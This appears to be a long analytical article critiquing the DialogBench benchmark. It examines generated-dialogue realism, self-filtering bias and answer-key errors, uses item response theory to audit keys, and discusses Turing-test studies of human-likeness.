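Newer methods therefore vary other features of the dialogues as well as the subject. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) generates medical conversations using seven conversation types, seven styles, nine patient profiles, three levels of health literacy and 15 categories of topic. It also starts a fifth of the conversations with small talk. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026), giving the simulated user an identity and a planned sequence of actions made the topics much more varied.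 With the full method, more than 70 percent of the dialogues generated for one scenario had a topic that no other dialogue shared.

### Unfriendly speakers

Ou and colleagues divided dialogue styles into friendly, neutral and unfriendly, and found that the basic prompt produced hardly any unfriendly dialogues. They argue that such dialogues are common in real life and that a human-like system should be able to cope with them. They revised the prompt so that GPT-4 gives both speakers random personalities before it writes the dialogue, with "a certain probability" of unfriendly ones, so that some conversations contain irony, insults or quarrels. The revised prompt did produce unfriendly dialogues, which corrected the bias to some extent.

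Without such an instruction, more recent generated dialogue can be just as cheerful. In *SpeechDialogueFactory*, 15.1 percent of the utterances are enthusiastic or passionate, 14.0 percent are grateful or appreciative, and only 1.1 percent are angry or frustrated.

To measure the effect of the instruction, Ou and colleagues removed it and tested GPT-4 again. These are its scores on the Chinese version, in percent:

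| Task | With the instruction | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn response | 77.75 | 91.03 | +13.28 |
| Emotion detection | 61.90 | 73.43 | +11.53 |
| Dialogue infilling | 79.22 | 89.39 | +10.17 |
| Knowledge-grounded response | 85.18 | 89.95 | +4.77 |
| All 12 tasks | 81.54 | 85.31 | +3.77 |

The other eight tasks gained 1.4 points or less, which could be chance with at most 931 items per task. The three largest gains make up more than three-quarters of the overall difference, and all are on tasks that depend on how a particular person feels or would react. Finding a date in a conversation is no harder when the speakers are rude, and the slot-filling score barely moved.

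Ou and colleagues conclude that unfriendly conversation is harder, and the pattern across tasks supports them. But the experiment measures only difficulty, and an item can become harder because it resembles real life or because its answer is less clear. After an insult, for example, an apology, a joke and another insult may all be plausible replies. Most of the items seem answerable, since three human experts tried 50 of the Chinese multi-turn response items and their majority answer was correct on 94 percent. Ou and colleagues didn't test people on items written without the instruction, though, so we don't know whether human scores fell as well.

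They don't report how common unfriendly talk is in real conversations, so they can't show that the items became more realistic. The prompt doesn't specify how often speakers should be unfriendly. It leaves the random choice to GPT-4, which may favor some options over others, as the models in Bian and colleagues' study did with occupations. Including some unfriendly speakers is surely more realistic than including almost none, but the right share is unknown.

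Rudeness may also be the wrong trait to add. *ECom-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 customer-service tasks while varying the simulated customer's personality. GPT-4o succeeded 58.3 percent of the time when the customer was calm, patient and clear. Its success rate fell only to 55.0 percent with an angry customer, but to 48.1 percent with an impatient one and 45.0 percent with a vague one. With a customer who was all three, it fell to 40.0 percent. The smaller gaps are uncertain with so few tasks, but a builder who wants realistic difficulty should probably consider other traits besides friendliness.

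The share of difficult speakers can affect some candidates more than others. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini's performance fell only a little when a simulated user was uncooperative in one way, while some other models' performance fell much more. When the user combined two kinds of uncooperative behaviour, GPT-4.1-mini's performance also fell significantly. The DialogBench experiment tested only GPT-4, so we can't tell from it whether unfriendly items increased or reduced GPT-4's lead.

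### How generated dialogues differ from human ones

Ou and colleagues did not compare their dialogues with human conversations, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this for other generated dialogues. One of the most consistent findings is that generated dialogues are too friendly. Bian and colleagues compared chats by eight models with two collections of conversations between paid crowd workers. The generated chats were more positive and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, came closest to the human tone.

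In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users played customers in the same 165 tasks. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that simulated customers were more polite than participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and that they asked more questions.

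*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that generated and real mental health conversations had a similar average tone but differed markedly in how emotions varied. *REALTALK* (2025) compared 21 days of people's chats with LoCoMo, a generated dataset. The human speakers differed widely in emotion, while the generated ones were much more alike and showed too much empathy. Adding enough angry dialogues to a benchmark could therefore correct its average tone but still leave speakers who are angry in much the same way from start to finish.

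Generated dialogues also vary too little in length. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), real medical dialogues averaged 34 turns with a standard deviation of 12, while the generated ones stayed close to 42. Individual generated turns also tend to contain too much information. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0 percent of human turns. A simulated customer may open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a real one might just mention a return under the name Sarah.

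Findings on vocabulary differ. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), models playing patients used more varied words and far fewer interjections than people trained to play patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human level of repetition but gave longer replies, and no model matched people on every measure. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* also found more varied words in generated conversations, along with more hedging. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* instead found a smaller share of distinct words and word pairs in its generated dialogues, and the share fell as the dataset grew. These results may be compatible, because a model can vary its words within one conversation but reuse the same expressions across many. Builders should therefore check the whole set of items as well as individual dialogues.

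Generated conversations also change the subject less. Bian and colleagues tracked keywords and found that those from the first few turns kept more of their influence than in human chats. In one example, someone mentions a park in the first turn, and the speakers keep returning to it and to things to do there. Many DialogBench questions are supposed to require the whole conversation, but speakers who stay on one subject and state everything in full are probably easier to follow than real people.

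The human conversations in these comparisons aren't entirely natural either. Bian and colleagues used conversations between paid strangers, and the customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were acting out instructions. Spontaneous talk between friends or relatives, which DialogBench often imitates, could differ from generated dialogue in other ways.

Describing human behaviour in the prompt has had limited success. Zhou and colleagues turned their findings into instructions for GPT-5-mini and tested them on 50 tasks. Some features became more humanlike, but overall similarity to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The experiment was small, but it suggests that correcting one habit can make others worse.

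Using human conversations directly looks more promising. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) has a language model repeatedly revise a program that writes personality instructions for simulated users. Each version is scored on 19 features of the resulting conversations, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back. A version scores well if a classifier labels its users as human and if they cover the range of behaviour found in real conversations, including 495 from customer service. Annotators who did not know the source judged the final users to be human 80.4 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as standard simulated users.

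Two other approaches need less searching. In a pilot for *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), moderate fine-tuning on real transcripts brought a small model closer to natural sentence patterns than prompting brought a much larger one. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap from real users. Combining pairs of simulators that captured different behaviours was a first step toward narrowing it.

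For a benchmark like DialogBench, using human conversations as a reference avoids part of the contamination problem. The real conversations guide the generator but do not appear in the test, so it matters less if the models being tested were trained on them.

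## How do the builders know that the answer key is right?

A wrong answer key takes a point from every candidate that answers correctly, so it hurts strong candidates more often than weak ones. DialogBench has 9,811 items, and people answered 1,200 of them. Only GPT-4, which had written the items, checked the key for the rest.

### GPT-4 as its own inspector

After GPT-4 wrote an item, Ou and colleagues prompted it to check the item as a data quality inspector. The prompt included the dialogue, question, options and key. It instructed GPT-4 to consider whether the question was clear and relevant to the dialogue and whether the keyed option answered it, then to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". They kept only the items that GPT-4 labelled "correct". This removed an average of 10.08 percent of items, or about 1,100 if 9,811 is the number that remained.

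The first of the filter's two assumptions is that GPT-4 can stand in for a human checker. Ou and colleagues cite the MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 usually agreed with human preferences. But predicting which of two replies people will prefer is a different task from noticing that an answer key is wrong.

*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of training medical language models, includes a more direct test with newer models. A clinician reviewed 60 synthetic medical items and found factual errors in six. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each caught three of the six. The agreement figures imply that they also flagged about nine and seven items, respectively, in which the clinician had found no factual error. Six errors are too few for a precise rate, and results on medical items may not carry over to everyday conversation. Still, a checker that misses half of the errors would leave many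 wrong keys in a benchmark.

The second assumption, that GPT-4 should be able to answer any correct item it has written, conflicts with DialogBench's own results. GPT-4 had approved every key in the finished benchmark, but when it took the test without seeing them, it contradicted about 14 percent of the English keys and 18 percent of the Chinese ones. On Chinese emotion detection, it contradicted 38 percent. The human experts' majority answer matched the key on 94 percent of the emotion items they tried, so most of the emotion keys that GPT-4 contradicted were probably right. This can happen because it is easier to decide that a character is jealous and then write the conversation than to work out the jealousy from the conversation alone.

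### How a filter can favour the model that runs it

A stricter filter would have the generator answer each question without seeing the key and keep only the items where its answer matches the key. This filter can distort a ranking even if every key is right, though it seems a natural way to apply the second assumption.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items with correct keys. The generator, a related model and an unrelated model each answer 900 correctly, so they are equally good. The builders then keep only the 900 items that the generator answers correctly. The unrelated model's errors are independent of the generator's, so only 10 of its 100 misses are among the discarded items. The related model misses half of the items that the generator misses, so 50 of its 100 misses are discarded.

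| Candidate | Score on all 1,000 items | Misses left among the 900 kept | Score on the kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| Relative | 90% | 50 | 94.4% |
| Unrelated rival | 90% | 90 | 90% |

The filter has created a 10-point gap between two equally good models without removing any faulty items. A larger benchmark would show the same gap. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) classifies this practice, scoring models on items chosen using their own outputs, as a form of circular analysis.

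DialogBench used a milder filter, in which GPT-4 saw the answer key when it judged whether an item was correct. Many items that GPT-4 would get wrong still passed, which is why it scored well below 100 percent. But a model probably approves a key more often when it would have chosen the same answer, so the filter may still somewhat favor items that GPT-4 gets right.

### What happened without the filter

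Ou and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the Chinese version without the filter, and its score fell from 81.54 to 77.27 percent. They conclude that the discarded items were incorrect.

We can roughly estimate GPT-4's accuracy on the discarded items from the reported figures. If those items made up 10.08 percent of the unfiltered Chinese set, spread evenly over the tasks, then 0.8992 × 81.54 + 0.1008 × x = 77.27, where x is GPT-4's accuracy on them, or about 39 percent. GPT-4 therefore chose the keyed answer for roughly four in five of the items it had approved and two in five of those it had rejected. We would expect this gap if the rejected keys were often wrong, but also if the keys were right and GPT-4 had rejected questions it misunderstood.

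The results for individual tasks give the first explanation some support. The largest drops were 12.27 points on offensive detection and 7.85 on relation classification. Both tasks have a preset answer, so GPT-4 had to write a dialogue to match it. The offensive-detection prompt also ruled out making the remark literally offensive. If GPT-4 wrote an insult so veiled that nobody would notice it, the preset answer would be wrong, and a good filter should remove the item. But the drop was only 3.42 points on inference, the other task with a preset answer, and 6.76 on emotion detection, where GPT-4 supplied the answer itself.

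Testing other candidates on the unfiltered set would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If the discarded keys were wrong, other strong models' answers should have contradicted them too. But Ou and colleagues ran only GPT-4 on that set, so the filter's effect on the ranking is unknown. The filter probably didn't decide first place on the Chinese version, where ChatGPT scored 70.42 percent. Even if ChatGPT had matched the key on every discarded item, it would have reached only about 73.4 percent, still below GPT-4's unfiltered score. But the filter could have widened GPT-4's lead or reordered closer candidates, such as Baichuan2-13B-Chat and InternLM-Chat-7B, which were only 0.29 points apart on the English version.

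### What the human check can show

For a human baseline, Ou and colleagues had three experts answer 50 randomly chosen items per task in each language. An item counted as correct if at least two experts chose the keyed option. The experts scored 92.50 percent in English and 93.33 percent in Chinese, so the majority failed to match the key on 45 of the 600 English items and 40 of the 600 Chinese ones.

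The experts' results are good evidence that most of the keys are defensible, because the experts had to answer the questions themselves, whereas GPT-4 as inspector only had to approve an answer. If three people guessed at random among four options, at least two would match the key only 16 percent of the time. Offensive detection has two options, so at least two would match half the time, which makes the check weaker. The experts scored 86 percent on that task in English and 84 percent in Chinese.

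The check doesn't show how many keys are wrong. Some of the 85 failures may have a wrong key, others may have two defensible answers, and others may just be hard. An item also passes if one expert in three disagrees, so a good deal of ambiguity could go undetected in tasks such as choosing the best next reply. The figures for single tasks are also imprecise, since a score of 92 percent on 50 items is compatible with a true rate from about 81 to 97 percent. Because the experts answered items from the finished benchmark, their scores don't show how many good items the filter removed.

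The baseline is also a poor guide to how well one person would do. Three people who are each right 83 percent of the time and make independent errors reach 92 percent by majority vote. GPT-4 scored 86.06 percent on the English version without the benefit of a vote, so it may have done about as well as a typical expert, even though it is more than six points below the human baseline.

### What audits of other tests have found

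Several groups have examined the answer key of LoCoMo, the generated dataset of long chats, which is also a popular test of AI memory. The fullest check, *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026), found errors in the keys to 99 of 1,540 questions, or 6.4 percent, so a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6 percent. One key names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption of the attached picture describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in a search string that somebody used to find the photo. Another key gets the date of "last Saturday" wrong, and 24 questions attribute a remark to the wrong speaker.

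The auditor builds memory systems, so it has an interest in the result, but it published every error for others to check. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which introduces a competing memory system, had already reported inaccurate keys in the same dataset. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) describes a separate fault in 446 further questions, which test whether a system declines to answer. The key is empty for 444 of them, so the scoring program marks any reply to them as wrong.

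A score can be wrong even when the key is right. LoCoMo's answers are free text, and GPT-4o mini commonly grades them against the key. When penfieldlabs submitted deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, GPT-4o mini accepted 62.81 percent of them. It caught most wrong names and dates but passed many vague replies. DialogBench avoids this problem because its answers are letters.

Error rates in other generated material vary widely. In a human audit of 150 synthetic programming tasks, *X-Coder* (2026) found that 12.7 percent had a wrong solution, even after the builders had verified both the solutions and the tests. The same share had wrong expected test outputs, but 94 percent of those errors were empty outputs, which a simple rule can catch. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that 149 of 150 items passed its annotators' checks. The annotators saw the answer key and checked whether the accompanying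 texts supported the intended answers. They took the underlying facts as given, so they would have missed a false fact in the source.

In a blinded audit, checkers record their own labels before they see the automatic ones, so the automatic labels can't sway them. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a test of whether models know their own limits, reports a blinded audit of 420 items by one author. The author's labels differed from the automatic ones on 42 items. In 40 of these, a program had misread a model's reply. Of the other two, one item was ambiguous and one was a real labelling error.

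That gives an overall error rate of 0.24 percent, but 220 of the 420 items came from a single experiment on spotting false premises, and only 50 came from the experiment built directly on the main bank of model-written questions. The one real error was among those 50, so the error rate there was 2 percent, with a wide margin of error. When five people labelled 600 items without seeing the automatic labels, all five agreed on 85.5 percent, so some disagreement is normal, and a single auditor can't show how much there is.

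People also write wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked two datasets for translating English into formal logic and found errors in about 42 percent of each. People wrote FOLIO, and GPT-4 generated MALLS. Correcting the errors changed models' scores by up to 23 points. A builder who replaces GPT-4's keys with human ones would still have to check them.

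### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, but the builders can use the candidates' answers to decide which questions to check first. The usual tool is item response theory, which exam designers developed to study test questions. It uses a table of which candidates got which questions right to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's properties, such as how hard it is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

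In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − z), where θ is the test-taker's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. On every question, more ability means a better chance. If the test-takers whose answers are marked right tend to have lower total scores than those whose answers are marked wrong, something is wrong, and an incorrect answer key is an obvious possible cause.

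*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a set of warning signals and tried them on nine benchmarks. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions confirmed flaws in up to 84 percent of them. Such flaws can greatly affect which models rank near the top. In GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards.

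A more detailed model has produced better results. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, write the chance that a model chooses the keyed answer as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, c, is roughly the chance of matching the key by luck. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models increasingly choose the real answer instead, and d falls toward 0. In this invented example, the item has four options, c = 0.25, a = 2 and b = 0, and the three models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2:

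| Chance of choosing the keyed answer | Weak model | Average model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right key (d = 1) | 26.3% | 62.5% | 98.7% |
| Wrong key (d = 0) | 24.6% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

The weak model is mostly guessing, so it behaves almost the same on a hard item as on an item with a wrong key. The method can tell the two apart by the strong model's results, because the best models still do better than the rest on a hard item with the right key.

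Land and Bikel used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, three with factual questions and four with replies to rank or compare. They first estimated each model's ability from items whose results matched the models' overall ranking, so that wrong answer keys wouldn't distort the estimates. They then fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if 0 explained the answers better.

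GPT-5.4 judged whether keys were right after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. It found a wrong key in 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items. Of all 874 flagged items, it judged 81 percent to be wrong or to have no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. That 3 percent amounts to roughly 550 items, so the method found somewhat more than half of the faulty ones. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many of the failures but sometimes judged a key correct when both answers were acceptable.

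### Three recurring kinds of error

The most common errors that Land and Bikel found come from using a mechanical rule to decide the key. RM-Bench, a test for models that score replies, makes a wrong reply by planting errors in a good one. In its hardest version, the good reply is very short and the flawed one is detailed. For a question about how to cook escargot, the reply marked correct was a one-sentence summary and the reply marked wrong was a full recipe. In other pairs, the reply that was supposed to contain an error didn't, so both replies were equally good. Newer dialogue benchmarks that decide the answer before the dialogue exists face a similar risk, because their key is right only if the generator wrote what the plan called for.

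Other errors came from older datasets. In one GSM8K question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The key gives the total as 150, and the right answer, 240, isn't among the options. A physics problem had the correct answer, 209.1 metres, until MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, turned it into a ten-option question with distractors written by a language model. Its key became 198.7 metres, and a third benchmark copied the mistake. LoCoMo's errors have also spread, because a successor called LoCoMo-Plus reuses all 1,540 questions unchanged, according to penfieldlabs.

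Questions in the last group have no single best answer. In one about a carriage ride, the first paid hour has a set price and each later hour costs "twice the cost", which could mean twice the first hour or twice the hour before. Dialogue benchmarks are probably most exposed to this kind of error. In DialogBench's personality-grounded items, all four replies are supposed to make sense, and readers may well disagree about which one fits the character best.

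### Where the method fails

The method is more accurate with more models. With all 114, 98 of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key, compared with 90 when 29 models were used and 71 with seven. DialogBench tested 26 models, close to the middle figure, but the method depends on strong models, and only GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored above 70 percent on either version. Today's models would make a much better panel.

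Strong models can also share a mistake. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test whose answer keys they treated as correct. On these six, the weak models guessed and the strong models chose the same tempting wrong option. The statistics look the same when the key is wrong, so a person still has to read the flagged items.

A benchmark that measures several skills is harder to audit. Truong and colleagues assume that one underlying ability explains the scores, and they show that sound items can look suspicious if it doesn't. On the English version of DialogBench, Qwen-7B scored 52.11 percent overall and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 65.44 percent. On emotion detection, however, Qwen-7B scored 56.67 percent and the tuned model only 20.27 percent. The two kinds of model answered by different methods, which may explain part of the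 reversal. Either way, an audit that pooled all 12 tasks could flag many emotion items whose keys are correct. Analysing each task and each kind of model separately would be safer.

The same analysis can expose a suspicious candidate. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores replies, agreed with 78 percent of the flagged keys in the tests that compare replies, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. A generator that takes its own test could show the same pattern because it may repeat the mistakes it made in the key. Such repeated mistakes are one source of self-bias.

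### Checks by several models

Builders can also ask several models to answer each new item before release. For *MIRROR*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 5,000 questions, and Wang kept a question only if at least two of three verifying models reached the same correct answer. Using models from different families makes it less likely that they all share one generator's mistake. It also spreads the selection effect over several models, but doesn't remove it. The filter removes questions that most of the verifiers get wrong, even if the key is right, so the finished test is too easy for those models and perhaps for related ones. Wang acknowledges that wrong keys may remain, and that the same check was unfinished for a second set of 597 tasks.

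Disagreement between models and the answer key is only weak evidence that the key is wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which the majority contradicted the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them, confirming an error in 23.8 percent and clearing the key in 65.4 percent. Deleting every flagged question would have removed more than two good questions for each bad one, and those good questions would have been ones that most models got wrong.

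Models are more useful for deciding which items people should review. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a model-assisted procedure ranked the most likely errors first, and a human annotator could bring the labels to 90 percent accuracy after reviewing 20 percent of one dataset and 5 percent of the other. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), models flagged suspected errors in a test of medical calculations, and physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed. Some of the questions had no valid answer. The paper proposes keeping those and changing the key to "not available", so that a model gets credit for declining to answer. Similarly, a dialogue benchmark could accept both replies when two are equally good.

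## Does a high score mean that a system converses like a human?

Even with a perfect answer key, a DialogBench score would measure only how well a system answers questions about conversations. Ou and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that GPT-4's first place "represents the strongest capabilities as a human-like dialogue system". Other tests define human-likeness differently, so they can rank the same systems quite differently.

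### DialogBench's definition

Ou and colleagues want dialogue systems to be human-like enough for people to form lasting connections with them. Such a system would meet a user's need for communication, affection and social belonging. They divide this goal into four qualities and test each with one or more of the 12 tasks. These are the English scores in percent, with averages for the 13 pre-trained (base) models and the 13 instruction-tuned ones:

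| Quality | Task | Base models | Tuned models | GPT-4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Slot filling (finding a detail) | 77.3 | 72.9 | 96.1 | 98 |
| Correctness | Intent classification | 59.8 | 72.2 | 94.0 | 96 |
| Correctness | Knowledge-grounded response | 59.6 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 92 |
| Correctness | Commonsense-aware response | 54.6 | 68.2 | 89.1 | 92 |
| Coherence | Dialogue infilling (finding a missing line) | 42.5 | 59.3 | 85.5 | 90 |
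| Coherence | Multi-turn response | 47.7 | 64.8 | 79.0 | 96 |
| Consistency | Personality-grounded response | 20.4 | 44.5 | 76.8 | 90 |
| Consistency | Relation classification | 41.8 | 68.2 | 88.7 | 96 |
| Consistency | Emotion detection | 56.8 | 45.6 | 73.9 | 92 |
| Consistency | Dialogue inference | 45.3 | 52.7 | 82.8 | 86 |
| Consistency | Dialogue summarization | 67.5 | 72.2 | 92.4 | 96 |
| Safety | Offensive detection | 40.3 | 53.8 | 84.5 | 86 |

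Consistency means that a reply suits the speaker's personality, feelings and relationships, and that a summary or inference agrees with what the speakers said. The safety task only tests whether a system notices other people's offensive remarks, so a system could catch them all and still make offensive remarks itself.

Most of these tasks measure understanding, which a good conversation partner needs, but more understanding doesn't always make a system more human-like. The experts' majority answer matched the English answer key 92.5 percent of the time, so a system that got every item right would be less like them than one that made about as many mistakes as they did.

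The definition also leaves out diversity and fluency, so it covers little of how a system talks. Generated and human conversation still differ clearly in tone, length and variety.

### Choosing a reply instead of writing one

In the invented example about the airport, a candidate that picks "I'd have to borrow a car, but yes" has taken into account that Mara sold her car. If it had to write the reply itself, it might produce three paragraphs about airport parking. It might also fail to account for the sale, because it would no longer have the option about filling the tank as a cue.

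GPT-4 wrote all the options, so even the right one may not sound like a person. It also wrote the earlier lines attributed to the candidate, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the candidate can recover from a clumsy question it asked or keep a promise it made earlier.

People who try to tell humans from machines mostly pay attention to things that the letter of a multiple-choice answer can't show. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked participants why they thought one of two chat partners was the human. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style (27 percent), such as typos, and the flow of the exchange (23 percent), such as avoiding questions.

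A direct test of the multiple-choice format would have the same systems write replies to the same dialogues and have people judge the replies. Some systems might do better when writing replies, since a small model can write a decent reply but still have trouble answering with a single letter.

### What the 26 models scored

In English, GPT-4 scored 86.06 percent, ChatGPT 78.08 percent, and the best open chat model, Baichuan2-13B-Chat, 68.85 percent. These models date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between GPT-4 and the open chat models may be partly due to size, because Ou and colleagues lacked the resources to test open chat models with more than 20 billion parameters.

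GPT-4's two lowest scores in both languages were for emotion and personality, and the tuned models' average scores were also lowest in these two areas. Ou and colleagues attribute this to training models as assistants, which teaches them to complete tasks at the expense of emotional perception. They also use this focus on tasks to explain the tuned models' lower scores on daily life.

### Does instruction tuning weaken emotional perception?

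For six models, Ou and colleagues tested both the base version and the developer's own chat version. Their emotion-detection scores, in percent, seem to support the claim:

| Model | English, base | English, tuned | Chinese, base | Chinese, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 70.00 | 54.80 | 67.21 | 55.80 |
| Baichuan-13B | 50.67 | 49.07 | 39.59 | 49.80 |
| InternLM-7B | 58.13 | 46.40 | 69.93 | 51.84 |
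| Mistral-7B | 57.86 | 47.73 | 57.16 | 40.62 |
| MOSS | 47.33 | 22.93 | 60.54 | 13.51 |
| Qwen-7B | 56.67 | 20.27 | 59.73 | 49.66 |

The tuned version scored lower than the base model in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But Ou and colleagues scored the base models by perplexity, which always produces an answer, whereas a tuned model had to write an answer letter that a program could find in its reply. The difference in scores may therefore reflect the scoring method as well as the training.

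Some of the tuned scores are too low to reflect poor emotional perception alone. MOSS scored 13.51 percent on the Chinese emotion items. Random guessing would give about 25 percent, and so would always answering A, because the builders shuffled the options. MOSS scored only 3.26 percent on Chinese relation classification. It may have repeatedly chosen plausible wrong options, but it seems more likely that many of its replies contained no letter that the program could read.

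Perplexity scoring has biases of its own. On the personality task, the base models averaged 20.36 percent in English, which is also below chance. All four replies are supposed to make sense, and perplexity scoring selects the most predictable one, which may not suit an unusual character. The tuned models averaged 44.47 percent, more than double the base models' score. The change of scoring method could explain both this higher score and the tuned models' lower score on perceiving emotion more easily than assistant training could.

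The Chinese scores add another reason for doubt. GPT-4 scored 61.90 percent on emotion, lower than four base models. One of them, LLaMA-65B, scored 68.32 percent in Chinese and only 59.20 percent in English, even though Meta trained it mostly on English. It probably didn't understand feelings better in Chinese than in English, or better than GPT-4 did. On the English version, GPT-4 beat every base model on emotion even though it is instruction-tuned, but it also wrote the items.

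Scoring both versions of each model by both methods would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the scoring method. Without that, the claim that tuning weakens emotional perception is unproven. Tuning might also change how a model answers rather than how well it recognizes emotion. The tuned models received one speaker's lines as their own earlier replies, so a question about that speaker's feelings could lead a model to answer that, as an assistant, it has no feelings.

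### Asking people to spot the machine

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game, a machine passes if people can't reliably tell it from a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports the results of a public online version. With its best prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. ChatGPT came second on DialogBench, but GPT-3.5, the model behind it, passed in 20 percent of games. ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns and swaps keywords, passed in 22 percent.

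*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people to be human 67 percent of the time.

The 2025 experiment was harder for the machines, because each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then had to choose between them. If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the AI half the time. Across 1,023 games, the results depended heavily on the prompt:

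| AI system | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out full stops, usually writes fewer than five words and doesn't claim to know much about the world. Models without it received only background information about the game and the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. GPT-4.5 succeeded twice as often with the persona as without it. Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train a model to behave this way permanently. Even so, a Turing-test result describes a model with a particular prompt, and without the right prompt a strong model can seem no more human than ELIZA.

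Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of their games, and knowledge can even count against a system. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a partner to be human because it didn't know something. DialogBench devotes four of its 12 tasks to correctness, so making a model more knowledgeable could raise its score and also make it easier to recognise as a machine.

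The result also depends on who the judges are. Llama with the persona fooled 65 percent of online workers but only 45 percent of undergraduates, who could ask about things that students on the same campus would know. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a simpler game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They recognised the bots 60 percent of the time.

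### Differences that people miss

If people can't tell a machine from a person, the two may write alike, or the people may be overlooking the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected responses by people and GPT models to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 participants then read pairs of responses and tried to identify either the human's or the AI's.

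Human judges' sensitivity, which is 0 when they can't tell the difference, fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It went from 1.36 to 0.77 when they looked for the AI answer and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human one. But a simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation still separated the answers with 98.3 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also much better than people at recognising answers from its own model generation, with a sensitivity of about 2. GPT-5's writing had therefore moved somewhat closer to people's, but much of its apparent human-likeness came from readers missing the differences that remained.

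Whole conversations show the same pattern. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the 2025 Turing test. The original interrogators had been right in 54.58 percent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.92 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, in 89.41 percent.

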